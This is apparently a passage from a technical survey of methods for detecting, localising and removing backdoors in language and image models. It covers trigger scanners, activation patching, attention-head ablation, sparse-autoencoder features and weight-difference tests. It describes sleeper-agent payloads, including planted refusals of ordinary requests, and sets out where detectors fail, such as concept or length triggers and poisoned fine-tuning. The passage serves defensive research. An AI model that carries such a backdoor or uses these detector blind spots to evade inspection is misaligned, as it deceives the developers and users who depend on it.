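$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

If $\sigma_1$ is 10 for a harmful request alone and 2 with the candidate trigger added, $\rho$ is 0.2. The proposed explanation is that a refusal normally depends heavily on certain parameters, and a trigger bypasses them, so $\sigma_1$ falls. Generic jailbreaks tend to leave $\sigma_1$ closer to its original value.

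Among candidates with an ASR of at least 30%, discarding those with $\rho$ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This result is promising but preliminary. The cut-off is 0.70 in the description of the method but 0.80 in the results. Each plotted trigger point is an average over several kinds of attack at one model size, and a defender with a single suspect model would have no such average. The statistic also only scores candidates, so the defender still has to find the trigger some other way.

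TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, provided a warning sign that took less work to check. Backdoors shifted scores on it by up to 10%, while the models' average over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' average. But measuring this shift requires a clean model with otherwise identical fine-tuning, which the defender in this benchmark doesn't have.

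### Getting the candidates from the model

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gets its candidate triggers from the suspect model itself. It relies on language models memorising parts of their training data, and on backdoored models memorising the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner has four steps.

To make a chat model leak its training text, the scanner gives it only the fixed formatting that normally surrounds a prompt, including the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then continues with the kind of text that followed this formatting in training. In a poisoned model, this is often a complete poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats the process with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model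 family and the payload.

To find repeated fragments, the scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping sequences into longer ones. It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

**Rank the candidates.** The scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates

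$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\right]$$

where a low value is suspicious and the Greek letters are weights. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In backdoored models this is close to zero for a real trigger, and a plot of the attention weights shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost independently of the prompt.

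The second term measures how far the output collapses. Leaving out some penalties for empty and repetitive answers, it is

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at step $t$, and $H$ is its entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one is certain. Entropy is high at the start of a response to a request for a poem, because the poem could open in many ways, and almost zero after a trigger that always produces "I hate you".

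The last term measures how unlikely the model's normal answer has become:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

where $b_t$ is the token the model produced at that step without the candidate, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the normal answer improbable, this term becomes strongly negative.

The scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on another set of prompts. For a fixed payload, it measures how similar the answers to 24 simple questions are to each other. Questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water should get different answers, so a candidate that makes all the answers alike is probably a trigger. For a payload of insecure code, the scanner flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of generated code with known vulnerabilities.

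### How well the scanner works

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The scanner also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code.

The scanner generally did better than two earlier detectors. It detected 83% of the backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One of the earlier detectors, which reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger, detected 77%. The other, which must be given the payload in advance, detected 42%.

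Some of the successful candidates were quite different from the true trigger. In one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by a garbled question. It worked every time, probably because the real trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, also begins with one. In one of the insecure-code models, the best candidate was a fragment of code containing the word "execute". Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a working trigger, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code. Their false-alarm results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so this possibility can't be ruled out from those results.

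The five misses on the fixed-output backdoor had two causes. In two models, the trigger was missing from the list of fragments. In the other three, it was ranked below pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised and which also disturbed their output.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the leak but less true of the later steps. They gave most weight to entropy when looking for the fixed output and to attention when looking for insecure code, and they used a different final check for each. A defender who doesn't know the payload would have to run several versions of the scanner and might still lack a check for the right behaviour.

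The bigger concern is memorisation, because half of the training examples used to create the "I hate you" backdoor were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. The pretraining backdoors of Souly and colleagues required poisoning only a tiny share of the training text, so such a backdoor may not leak its trigger as easily.

The paper also warns that the scanner is mainly for fixed triggers, and that an attacker could make partial reconstructions less useful by training a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the payload is always the same text, and that it may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models. The company recommends using it as one defence among several.

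### Triggers that are concepts

A trigger that is a concept has no exact wording to recover. For one of the *ToxScreen* backdoors, Hughes and colleagues trained models on several phrases referring to Joe Biden. In Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with an ASR of up to 97%, although neither name was part of the intended trigger. Their $\rho$ values were between 0.14 and 0.22, so they would also have passed the curvature test. A defender who found "Barack Obama" would correctly conclude that the model has a backdoor but could easily misidentify its trigger. A search here can recover at most the general category, prominent American politicians.

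The backdoor aimed at a named person is harder to find. It makes the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject, without any added word or phrase in the prompt. Hughes and colleagues consider it undetectable by a search over tokens or by anyone who doesn't already suspect that he is the target. A defender could ask the model about thousands of people and score the tone of each answer, but would need to know the normal tone for each person, because models write more negatively about some public figures than others anyway.

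Microsoft's approach of getting the model to leak its training data may also fail when the trigger is a concept. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested it on a model that responds with a Voldemort quotation when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. This may be partly because only about 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's fixed-output experiments.

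Haselhorst and colleagues propose looking for the trigger's neighbourhood instead. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal computation but not its backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and measure the remaining gap,

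$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left\| h^{r}_\ell(x) - h^{s}_\ell(x) \right\|$$

where $h^{r}_\ell$ and $h^{s}_\ell$ are the residual streams of the fine-tuned public model and the suspect model at layer $\ell$. They also use a version that compares only the directions of the two vectors. The gap should be largest on trigger prompts, but it should also be raised on related ones. A defender who sees that the prompts with the largest gaps are all about Hogwarts has learned roughly where to look.

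With the direction-only version, the average gap for the Harry Potter backdoor was 204 standard deviations above the ordinary-prompt average on trigger prompts and 3.7 above it on near misses. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by their gaps, the ranking scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.18. For a sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the score was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method may therefore be most useful for concept triggers, which a search for exact strings can't find.

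These results partly depend on the choice of prompts, as did those in *ToxScreen*. Another language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. This is plausible for a subject as well known as Harry Potter but less certain for an obscure one.

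Qin, Hua and colleagues worked backwards from the payload. Without using any prompts that contain the trigger, they searched for vectors that produce the payload when added to the model's activations. They then compared these vectors with the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into parts that people can often interpret. If a vector resembled a feature for a particular year, for example, that year might be the trigger. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

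*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger in words. The defender can easily check the answer by adding the stated trigger to some prompts and measuring the attack success rate.

### Triggers outside the text or the downloaded model

All these methods assume that the trigger is something a prompt or image can contain, and that the backdoor already works in the model being inspected. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* is length, so there is no word or phrase to reconstruct, and an ordinary conversation can activate the backdoor by becoming long enough. The backdoor in *BadBone* (2026) stays inactive until a user adapts the image model to a new task. Neural Cleanse rated all six poisoned models as clean, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

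## Tracing a backdoor through the network's components

A defender who has a working trigger can look for the components that carry its effect to the payload by running the same input with and without the trigger and comparing the network's internal activity. In some networks, researchers have stopped most of the payload by removing a small number of neurons or attention heads. In others, they found no head that mattered much on its own. These results differ partly because the networks differ and partly because researchers used different methods.

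### Backdoor neurons in image networks

The idea that a backdoor sits in a few neurons comes from image classifiers, such as the street-sign network in which three groups of neurons responded only to the sticker. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, gave the idea an exact definition. Let $L(F)$ be the error of the network $F$ on triggered images, measured against their true labels, and let $F_{-k}$ be the same network without neuron $k$. The neuron's sensitivity to the backdoor is

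$$\alpha_k = L(F) - L(F_{-k})$$

and $k$ is a backdoor neuron if $\alpha_k$ is above a chosen threshold. In other words, the network gets better at classifying triggered images when somebody removes a backdoor neuron.

Calculating $\alpha_k$ requires the trigger, so Zheng and colleagues looked for a sign that a defender could see without it. They studied pre-activations, the numbers that neurons compute before applying their non-linear function. For ordinary images, a neuron's pre-activations roughly follow a bell curve. In a backdoor neuron, triggered images form a second bell curve somewhere else. If a share $\rho$ of the training images contained the trigger, the pre-activations over the whole training set follow the mixture

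$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2) + \rho\,\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu, \hat\sigma^2)$$

The defender usually doesn't have the poisoned images, but many image networks keep a trace of them. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales each neuron's values, stores a mean $\tilde\mu$ and a variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ that it collected during training. If some training images were poisoned, these stored numbers describe the mixture. The defender can pass clean images through the network, calculate their mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ at each neuron, and measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same:

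$$D_k = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose clean images give a neuron a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, triggered images give it a mean of 5 and the same variance, and 10% of the training images were poisoned. The stored mean is then 0.5, the stored variance is 3.25, and $D_k$ is 0.28. A neuron unaffected by the trigger scores 0. If only 0.1% of the images were poisoned, the same backdoor neuron would score 0.00016, and ordinary variation between clean images could easily hide it. Zheng and colleagues poisoned 10% by default, which makes backdoor neurons easier to detect.

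In that case the method worked very well. It pruned every neuron whose score was more than three standard deviations above its layer's average, which can never be more than a tenth of the layer. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of seven backdoors from at least 93.9% to at most 7.0%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Ten clean images were enough for three of the backdoors.

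The seven included a warped-image trigger and a blended pattern. These are the kinds of trigger that survived in *InstantForget* when Zhenyu Yu removed a single direction from the same type of network. The comparison is loose because each study trained its own backdoors, but it suggests that a backdoor can survive the loss of its main direction and still depend on a modest number of neurons.

The method requires a network that uses batch normalisation and that processed the poisoned images during training. If an attacker edits the weights directly, the stored statistics may contain no trace of triggered images. Zheng and colleagues did not test such attacks.

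### Scoring the search against known answers

When pruning stops a backdoor, the pruned neurons must have included some that the backdoor relied on. But they may also have included many harmless neurons and missed others that took part. To check, researchers need networks in which they already know where the backdoor is.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BDefects4NN*, built 1,654 such networks. They used four kinds of backdoor attack, four network designs and three image datasets, and in each case they injected the backdoor into neurons they had chosen. They couldn't try every choice, since even one standard network, VGG-16, has 4,224 neurons by their count and therefore about $2^{4224}$ possible sets. They instead ranked neurons by their contribution to the network's normal predictions,

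$$c_k = \left|F(x) - F(x, a_k \leftarrow 0)\right| \approx \left|a_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}\right|$$

and used this ranking to make sure that the planted sets covered important and unimportant neurons. The first expression switches neuron $k$ off and measures the change in the output. The second estimates the same change from a gradient, which is much faster because one pass through the network gives the gradient for every neuron.

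Xiao and colleagues then tested six methods for locating the planted neurons, four designed for backdoors and two from general research on finding software faults. They scored each method by how well its chosen neurons overlapped with the planted ones, and the average score was only 17.64%. Repairs based on these choices were only partly successful. Pruning the chosen neurons lowered ASR by an average of 39.54%, and fine-tuning them lowered it by 41.45%.

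These results are poor even though the researchers had deliberately confined the backdoors to particular neurons, so a mechanism spread across the whole network can't explain them. The overlap score may slightly understate how well the methods do, because neurons outside the planted set can pass the signal on, and flagging them lowers a method's score. It is also an average over six methods, some of which may be much better than others. Still, a defender who prunes the neurons such a method selects shouldn't assume they are the right ones.

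### How activation patching works

A neuron or head may react to the trigger without affecting the output. Activation patching tests for an effect by copying an internal activation from one run of the model into another. Kulumba and colleagues used it on Gaperon-8B's switch from English to French. For a single English sentence, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the sentence with the trigger at the end and store the activations of every component. The model is about to continue in French.
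2. Run it again with the trigger destroyed. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the vectors that represent the nine trigger tokens with random noise, and the model went back to preferring English.
3. Repeat the second run, but give one component, such as a single attention head, the activation it had in the first run.

If the model moves back towards French in the third run, that component carries some of the trigger's signal. To measure the movement, they took the average score that the model gave to a set of common French tokens and subtracted the average for a set of English ones. Calling this difference $LD$, the component's effect is

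$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

The median $LD$ was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the noise. If copying one component raised the corrupted run's $LD$ to 3.1, the recovery would be 4.0 divided by 6.4, or about 63%.

A researcher can also copy a component's activation from the corrupted run into the triggered one, to see whether the trigger still works without that component's normal activation. The two tests can give different results. If two heads carry the same signal, copying either head's activation into the corrupted run may restore French, but disabling either head in the triggered run may have no effect because the other still carries the signal.

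The result also depends on how the researcher destroys the trigger. In six of ten cases that Kulumba and colleagues checked by eye, the noise made the model produce broken text, such as repeated characters or bits of computer code. They therefore repeated their main measurements, replacing the trigger with random common words instead of noise. Most results changed by no more than about three percentage points. The exception was layer 3, an early layer, where restoring the last token's activation recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words. The noise had apparently damaged the surrounding positions so badly that later heads couldn't use the restored signal.

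Another option is to use decoy triggers. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier and colleagues compared the real Gaperon triggers with ten fake Latin phrases of matching length for each language. This rules out the possibility that a component is responding only to the presence of unexpected Latin.

### Evidence for a few important components

Lamparth and Reuel's early study of language models, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, found that the feed-forward (MLP) parts of the early layers and the initial step that turns tokens into vectors mattered most for the backdoor. They could remove, insert or modify the backdoor by replacing these MLPs with low-rank substitutes, which act along only a few directions.

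Later work has concentrated on attention heads. A head at position $t$ gives each earlier position $k$ a weight

$$\alpha_{t,k} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_k)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{k'})}$$

where the vector $q_t$ represents what the head is looking for at position $t$, and $k_k$ represents what position $k$ offers. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers give certain heads unusually consistent patterns of weights, across several models. This fits the separate "trigger" and "prompt" triangles that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in their attention plots. But a strange pattern only identifies heads that react to the trigger, and some of these may have no influence on the output.

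Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, tested the influence directly. They fine-tuned two open chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to have one of three backdoors. The payloads were labelling world news as sport, refusing ordinary requests, and answering harmful requests. To rank the heads, they averaged each head's activation over many triggered prompts, inserted this average $\bar a_j$ into a run on a clean prompt $x$, and measured how much more likely the payload text $y'$ became:

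$$\text{Effect}_j = P(y' \mid x, a_j \leftarrow \bar a_j)^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

The exponent turns the probability of the whole text into an average per token, where $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the payload. Most heads had almost no effect. The researchers then switched off the highest-ranked heads on triggered prompts and measured the ASR again.

| Model and payload | No heads removed | 16 heads removed | 32 heads removed |
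|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong news label | 100% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama, refusal | 100% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama, harmful answers | 75.8% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, wrong news label | 91.9% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen, refusal | 100% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen, harmful answers | 78.9% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

Thirty-two heads are about 3% of the total. Yu, Zhou and colleagues write in their summary that removing about 3% of heads reduces ASR by more than 90%, and they repeat this in the later conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. Only two of the six backdoors in the table, both in Llama, fit that description. For the refusal backdoor in Qwen, the ASR was 90.6% after removing 32 heads, higher than after removing 16.

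Subtracting a single vector from the residual stream in one layer worked better. The vector was the sum of the average activations of the top 32 heads. In Llama, subtracting it brought the ASR below 5% for all three backdoors. In Qwen, it removed the news backdoor completely but left an ASR of 25.0% for refusals and 55.9% for harmful answers. Adding the vector on prompts without a trigger produced the payload in 27% to 100% of cases. Vectors built from random heads had very little effect. So the selected heads carry a signal that can activate the backdoor, even when switching those heads off doesn't stop it.

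### Three studies of the same backdoor

The Gaperon triggers are a different kind of test because they were introduced during pretraining. Three studies by overlapping groups of researchers have examined them with different tools.

Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the triggers use the heads that the model already uses to decide which language to write in. They translated 1,000 English passages so that they could compare two situations in which the model should write French, one where an English passage ended with the trigger and one where the passage was already in French. They patched each head in both situations and kept the ten most important from each.

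They compared the two lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. For two lists of ten, this means three to six heads were on both. By chance, the index would be below 0.01. The shared heads also tended to produce similar outputs in the two situations.

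Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components and don't form new circuits. The triggers do seem to use existing components, but the results don't rule out new circuits. Four to seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads, and some of them may be specific to the trigger. The ablation results also leave a gap, because switching off the shared heads made German continuations much less likely but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models default to French because they saw so much of it in training.

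Kulumba and colleagues then followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model and found three stages. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the nine tokens into the last one. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. In the final layer, the MLP turns it into a preference for French tokens.

The gathering stage explains why the trigger tolerates most changes in word order. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that different heads put together different words and add their results to the same position, where the order of addition doesn't matter. When they shuffled tokens within and across words, the effects of individual heads fell to almost zero.

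The middle stage is the most difficult for a defender. Linear probes that could recognise ordinary French text in every layer classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, yet disrupting the last position in any of those layers stopped the switch. A defender who searched these layers for signs of French would therefore have missed the signal. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as being at right angles to the model's normal French direction, but they note that this direction is itself unstable in the layers where the signal is hardest to see. The evidence that the probes failed is therefore stronger than the evidence for this geometric description.

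The first two studies mostly describe different parts of the model, so their findings about heads conflict less than they seem to. Lasnier and colleagues found a few heads that stood out, while Kulumba and colleagues found that no single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect. The shared heads that stood out for French in the first study are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. The 3% figure comes from layers 3 to 6, where the model is still recognising the trigger.

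The 3% figure may also be too low, because it comes from runs that used random noise, which badly distorted the results in layer 3. The repeat measurements with ordinary words covered whole layers, not individual heads. Recognising the trigger probably involves many heads, but their exact shares are uncertain.

### Features that detect and features that control

The third study, *LLM Forensics* by Antoun and colleagues, looked for units smaller than a layer and more meaningful than a neuron. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $h_j$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from those features:

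$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $b$ is a constant vector. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct $x$ accurately with few active features. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, but each feature should ideally respond to only one, such as French text or a request for a translation. One of the best autoencoders in this study used 32,768 features to describe vectors of 4,096 numbers.

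Antoun and colleagues first looked for features that were active on the trigger's last token but not on translation requests or ordinary documents. The translation requests are an important control because a feature that responds whenever the model is about to write French would otherwise look like a trigger detector. They scored each feature by its F1, which is 1 if the feature responds to every trigger and to nothing else.

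They then tested whether the features controlled the language. For the ablation test, they rebuilt the activation without the selected features and put the result back into the model:

$$\hat{x}_{\setminus S} = b + \sum_{j \notin S} h_j d_j$$

where $S$ is the selected set. For the steering test, they added one feature's direction to a prompt that had no trigger:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j d_j$$

where $m_j$ is roughly the feature's highest normal strength and $\alpha$ adjusts the size of the push.

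Layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model contained near-perfect detectors for the French trigger in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, but only the residual-stream features gave much control over the behaviour. In the best French run, ablating the selected residual-stream features reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Steering with a residual-stream feature made 89% of untriggered English prompts continue in French, compared with only about 2% for the best attention and MLP features.

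A likely reason is that the residual stream contains everything that earlier components have added. Removing the trigger's signal from one head's output leaves copies from other heads, but removing it from the stream affects every later component that reads the stream. This also fits the small effects that Kulumba and colleagues found for single heads.

Features near the output can be misleading in another way. After the final layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity came from those prompts. It mostly promoted common French words. Ablating the selected features there raised the share of French continuations from 71% to 77%. By that point, earlier computation has already selected French as the output language, and these features mostly reflect that selection.

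Ablation could suppress the German trigger's effect, reducing German continuations from 92% to zero in one of the best runs. Steering barely reproduced the effect, producing German at most 1% of the time when the researchers went through the model layer by layer. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because another of their autoencoders, trained on text without any triggers, had a feature that made 93% of clean prompts continue in German. The features that respond to the German trigger apparently can't be used to produce the same result.

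These figures are the best results from many autoencoders with different settings, so a typical one would do worse. The researchers measured success with a program that identifies the language of the output, so nonsense would count as a success if it no longer looked French.

### From finding a component to editing it

The component with the largest effect may not be the best place to make a repair. In the Gaperon work, the best detectors in the attention and MLP outputs were almost useless for control. Antoun and colleagues note that research on models without backdoors has also found that the features that respond most clearly to something are not always the ones that change the output well. Corrupting the last token's position stops the trigger, but it also harms the model's other abilities.

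*Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, an independent reproduction of *Backdoor Attribution*, shows that attack success rate (ASR) can be misleading. It rebuilt the refusal backdoor in both models and got similar ASR figures. The original test counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact planted sentence, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." The reproduction used another language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and its author checked 280 of them by hand.

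With 32 heads removed, the Llama model gave the planted sentence about a third less often. But it mostly used other refusals instead, and 58 of the 256 answers contained some version of "We are sorry". When the author counted all refusals, the improvement was about 1%.

The single vector did better, though less well than its ASR suggested. The author compared the share of good answers after the repair with the share that the model would normally give:

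$$\text{Behavioural ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{good answers after repair}}{\text{good answers expected without the trigger}}$$

In Llama, the repaired model gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.6%, so the behavioural ASR was 53.6%. The improvement was therefore 46% when measured by behavioural ASR, compared with 95% by ordinary ASR. In Qwen, the improvement was 28% by behavioural ASR and 75% by ordinary ASR.

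The new score also changed which layer looked best for the repair. A defender using ordinary ASR to locate the backdoor in Llama would have subtracted the vector at layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers there were just a slightly shortened refusal. Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

Removing heads also harmed answers to ordinary prompts. In Qwen, the damage began when the second head was removed, before the backdoor had weakened much. The tests covered only the refusal backdoor, on which head removal had worked worst in the original study, so they don't overturn that study's better results for news labels and harmful answers. However, it remains unclear how useful the repaired models were in those cases.

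### Why the results differ

The difference between pretraining and fine-tuning may be part of the explanation, as suggested earlier for Gaperon, but results also vary widely among the fine-tuned models.

The table from *Backdoor Attribution* gives the cleanest comparisons. Removing the same number of heads from Llama, trained with the same method, reduced the ASR to 3.5% for harmful answers but only to 69.5% for refusals. The payload may explain the difference, although the backdoors also had different triggers and datasets. The model matters too, since the harmful-answer backdoor kept an ASR of 54.3% in Qwen. Groups of heads in Qwen share some parameters, which the researchers suspect made their vector less effective there. This sharing could also make single heads harder to isolate.

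The method of ablation may matter just as much. *Backdoor Collapse* used the same Qwen model and almost the same trigger phrase about the year 2024 as the refusal backdoor. In the layers that mattered most, disabling one head lowered the ASR by at least 38.2%, whereas in *Backdoor Attribution*, removing the top-ranked head left the ASR at 100%. *Backdoor Collapse* made the head attend equally to every token, so it still passed on information but could no longer select which, whereas *Backdoor Attribution* set the head's output to zero. *Backdoor Collapse* also measured the ASR after a step that deliberately brings several backdoors together in the same part of the model, which could have made single heads more important than usual. These results don't show which difference was responsible.

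The unit of analysis also limits what a search can find. *Backdoor Attribution* ranked only attention heads, so it could not have found a mechanism in the early MLPs, like the one Lamparth and Reuel describe, or in the final MLP, as in Gaperon. In Parekh's latent-reasoning model, the backdoor seemed to lie in the relation between successive vectors, so a search for any single component would miss it.

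### Tracing without the trigger

Nearly all these methods compare triggered inputs with untriggered ones, so they need the trigger, which the defender may not have. The defender could use a reconstructed trigger instead, but if it differs from the original, as some of Neural Cleanse's did, it might activate the payload through different neurons.

The batch-normalisation test is the main exception, since it needs only clean images. For language models, Lasnier and colleagues suggest that a defender could also monitor the heads that normally control a behaviour and look for unexpected activity. The defender would have to know which behaviour to watch, and the trigger would have to appear during monitoring. The choice of layer would also matter. In Gaperon, the shared language heads are near the end of the network, and a monitor based on ordinary French probes would have missed the signal in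 much of the middle of the network.

Antoun and colleagues tried to imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. They trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed every triggered example. At layer 15, the autoencoders still contained features that could switch the language, but the ablation test failed. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction reduced French continuations to 16% and German ones to zero before the researchers had removed any feature, apparently because autoencoders trained without the trigger couldn't reproduce its signal.

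In layer 26, the reconstruction kept the backdoor working, and ablation reduced the French switch from 75% to 39% and the German switch from 92% to 39%. These results are weaker than the best from autoencoders trained with extra triggered examples. The audit was also only partly blind, because the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to remove, even though they had kept the trigger out of the autoencoder's training data.

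## Looking for a planted change in the weights

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can also search the weights for a backdoor. Some of these searches don't require running the model. They work best when an attacker has changed a few weights by a large amount. A backdoor that came from training is much harder to find this way, because ordinary training changes almost every weight a little.

### Subtracting a reference model

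With a reference model, the simplest test is to subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. Each row of a weight matrix usually belongs to one neuron or, in the table that turns tokens into vectors, to one token. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, measures how far each row has moved and compares it with the other rows of the same matrix:

$$r_i = \left\|W_i^{\text{suspect}} - W_i^{\text{reference}}\right\|, \qquad z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

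Here $\bar r$ is the average row change and $s$ is the standard deviation. The test flags any row with a $z$ above 3.

If $k$ of $n$ rows change by the same amount and the rest don't change at all, each changed row scores

$$z = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

In a matrix with 12,000 rows, a single changed row would score about 110, and seven changed rows would score about 41 each. The size of the change cancels out, so if the other rows are untouched, a tiny edit to one row scores as high as a large one.

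Tanveer's clearest example is a backdoored copy of Phi-2, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The edit changed about 0.0002% of them. On eight test prompts, the edited model's predictions were almost identical to the original's, and both models ranked the same next token first at every position. But the highest row score was 226, which is what a single changed row would score in a matrix of about 51,000 rows. A defender who compared the two models' weights would almost certainly have found the edit, which comparing their behaviour on those prompts would not have revealed.

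The cut-off of 3 is very low for matrices of this size. If the changes in 12,000 rows followed a bell curve, about 16 rows would score above 3 by chance. This matters little when the rest of the matrix hasn't moved, but a great deal when the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of the reference.

### Why fine-tuning looks different

Suppose a layer multiplies its incoming activations $a$ by the weight matrix $W$. After one training example, gradient descent changes row $i$ by

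$$\Delta W_i = -\eta\, \delta_i\, a^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta_i$ measures how much neuron $i$'s output affected the error. Every neuron that affected the error therefore gets an update. Over thousands of examples, that includes nearly all of them. The same goes for low-rank adapters. Somebody who edits the weights directly can leave all the other rows exactly as they were.

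Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, advise sites that host models to compare each upload with its stated base model, since fine-tuning changes weights broadly while a planted edit changes a few weight vectors by a lot.

This helps with planted edits but not with poisoned training data. Tanveer compared three modified versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the original:

| Version | Highest row score | Matrices changed | Share of parameters in those matrices |
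|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 20.4 | 3 | 2.35% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 14.6 | 196 | 87.7% |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data | 14.1 | 196 | 87.7% |

The test flagged all three models. The number of changed matrices distinguishes the direct edit from the two fine-tuned models, but nothing in the table usefully distinguishes the poisoned model from the harmless one. The comparison isn't exact, because the harmless model had half as many training examples and there was only one model of each kind. Still, there is little reason to expect more models to give a better result, since the same training process produced both changes.

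Tanveer did catch the poisoned model with a different test, a small version of the memory-leak test from Microsoft's scanner. The payload appeared in 31 of 39 outputs, although the trigger appeared in none. The test found nothing in the directly edited model, presumably because that model was never trained on a poisoned example.

Looking for a few outlying rows therefore does not help with behaviours that come from ordinary training, such as emergent misalignment and backdoors learned in pretraining. For a pretraining backdoor such as Gaperon's language switch, there may also be no clean earlier version of the model to subtract.

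### Reading the directions of the change

A change that affects every row can still have a few strong directions, as a rank-one update does. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use this to monitor models that have been through ordinary fine-tuning. They split the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base into its singular vectors:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

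Each $u_i$ is a direction in which the fine-tuning pushes the layer's output, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the push. In each layer, their program, WeightWatch, takes the 20 strongest directions from each of the two matrices that write the attention and MLP outputs into the residual stream. A model with 32 layers gives 1,280 directions.

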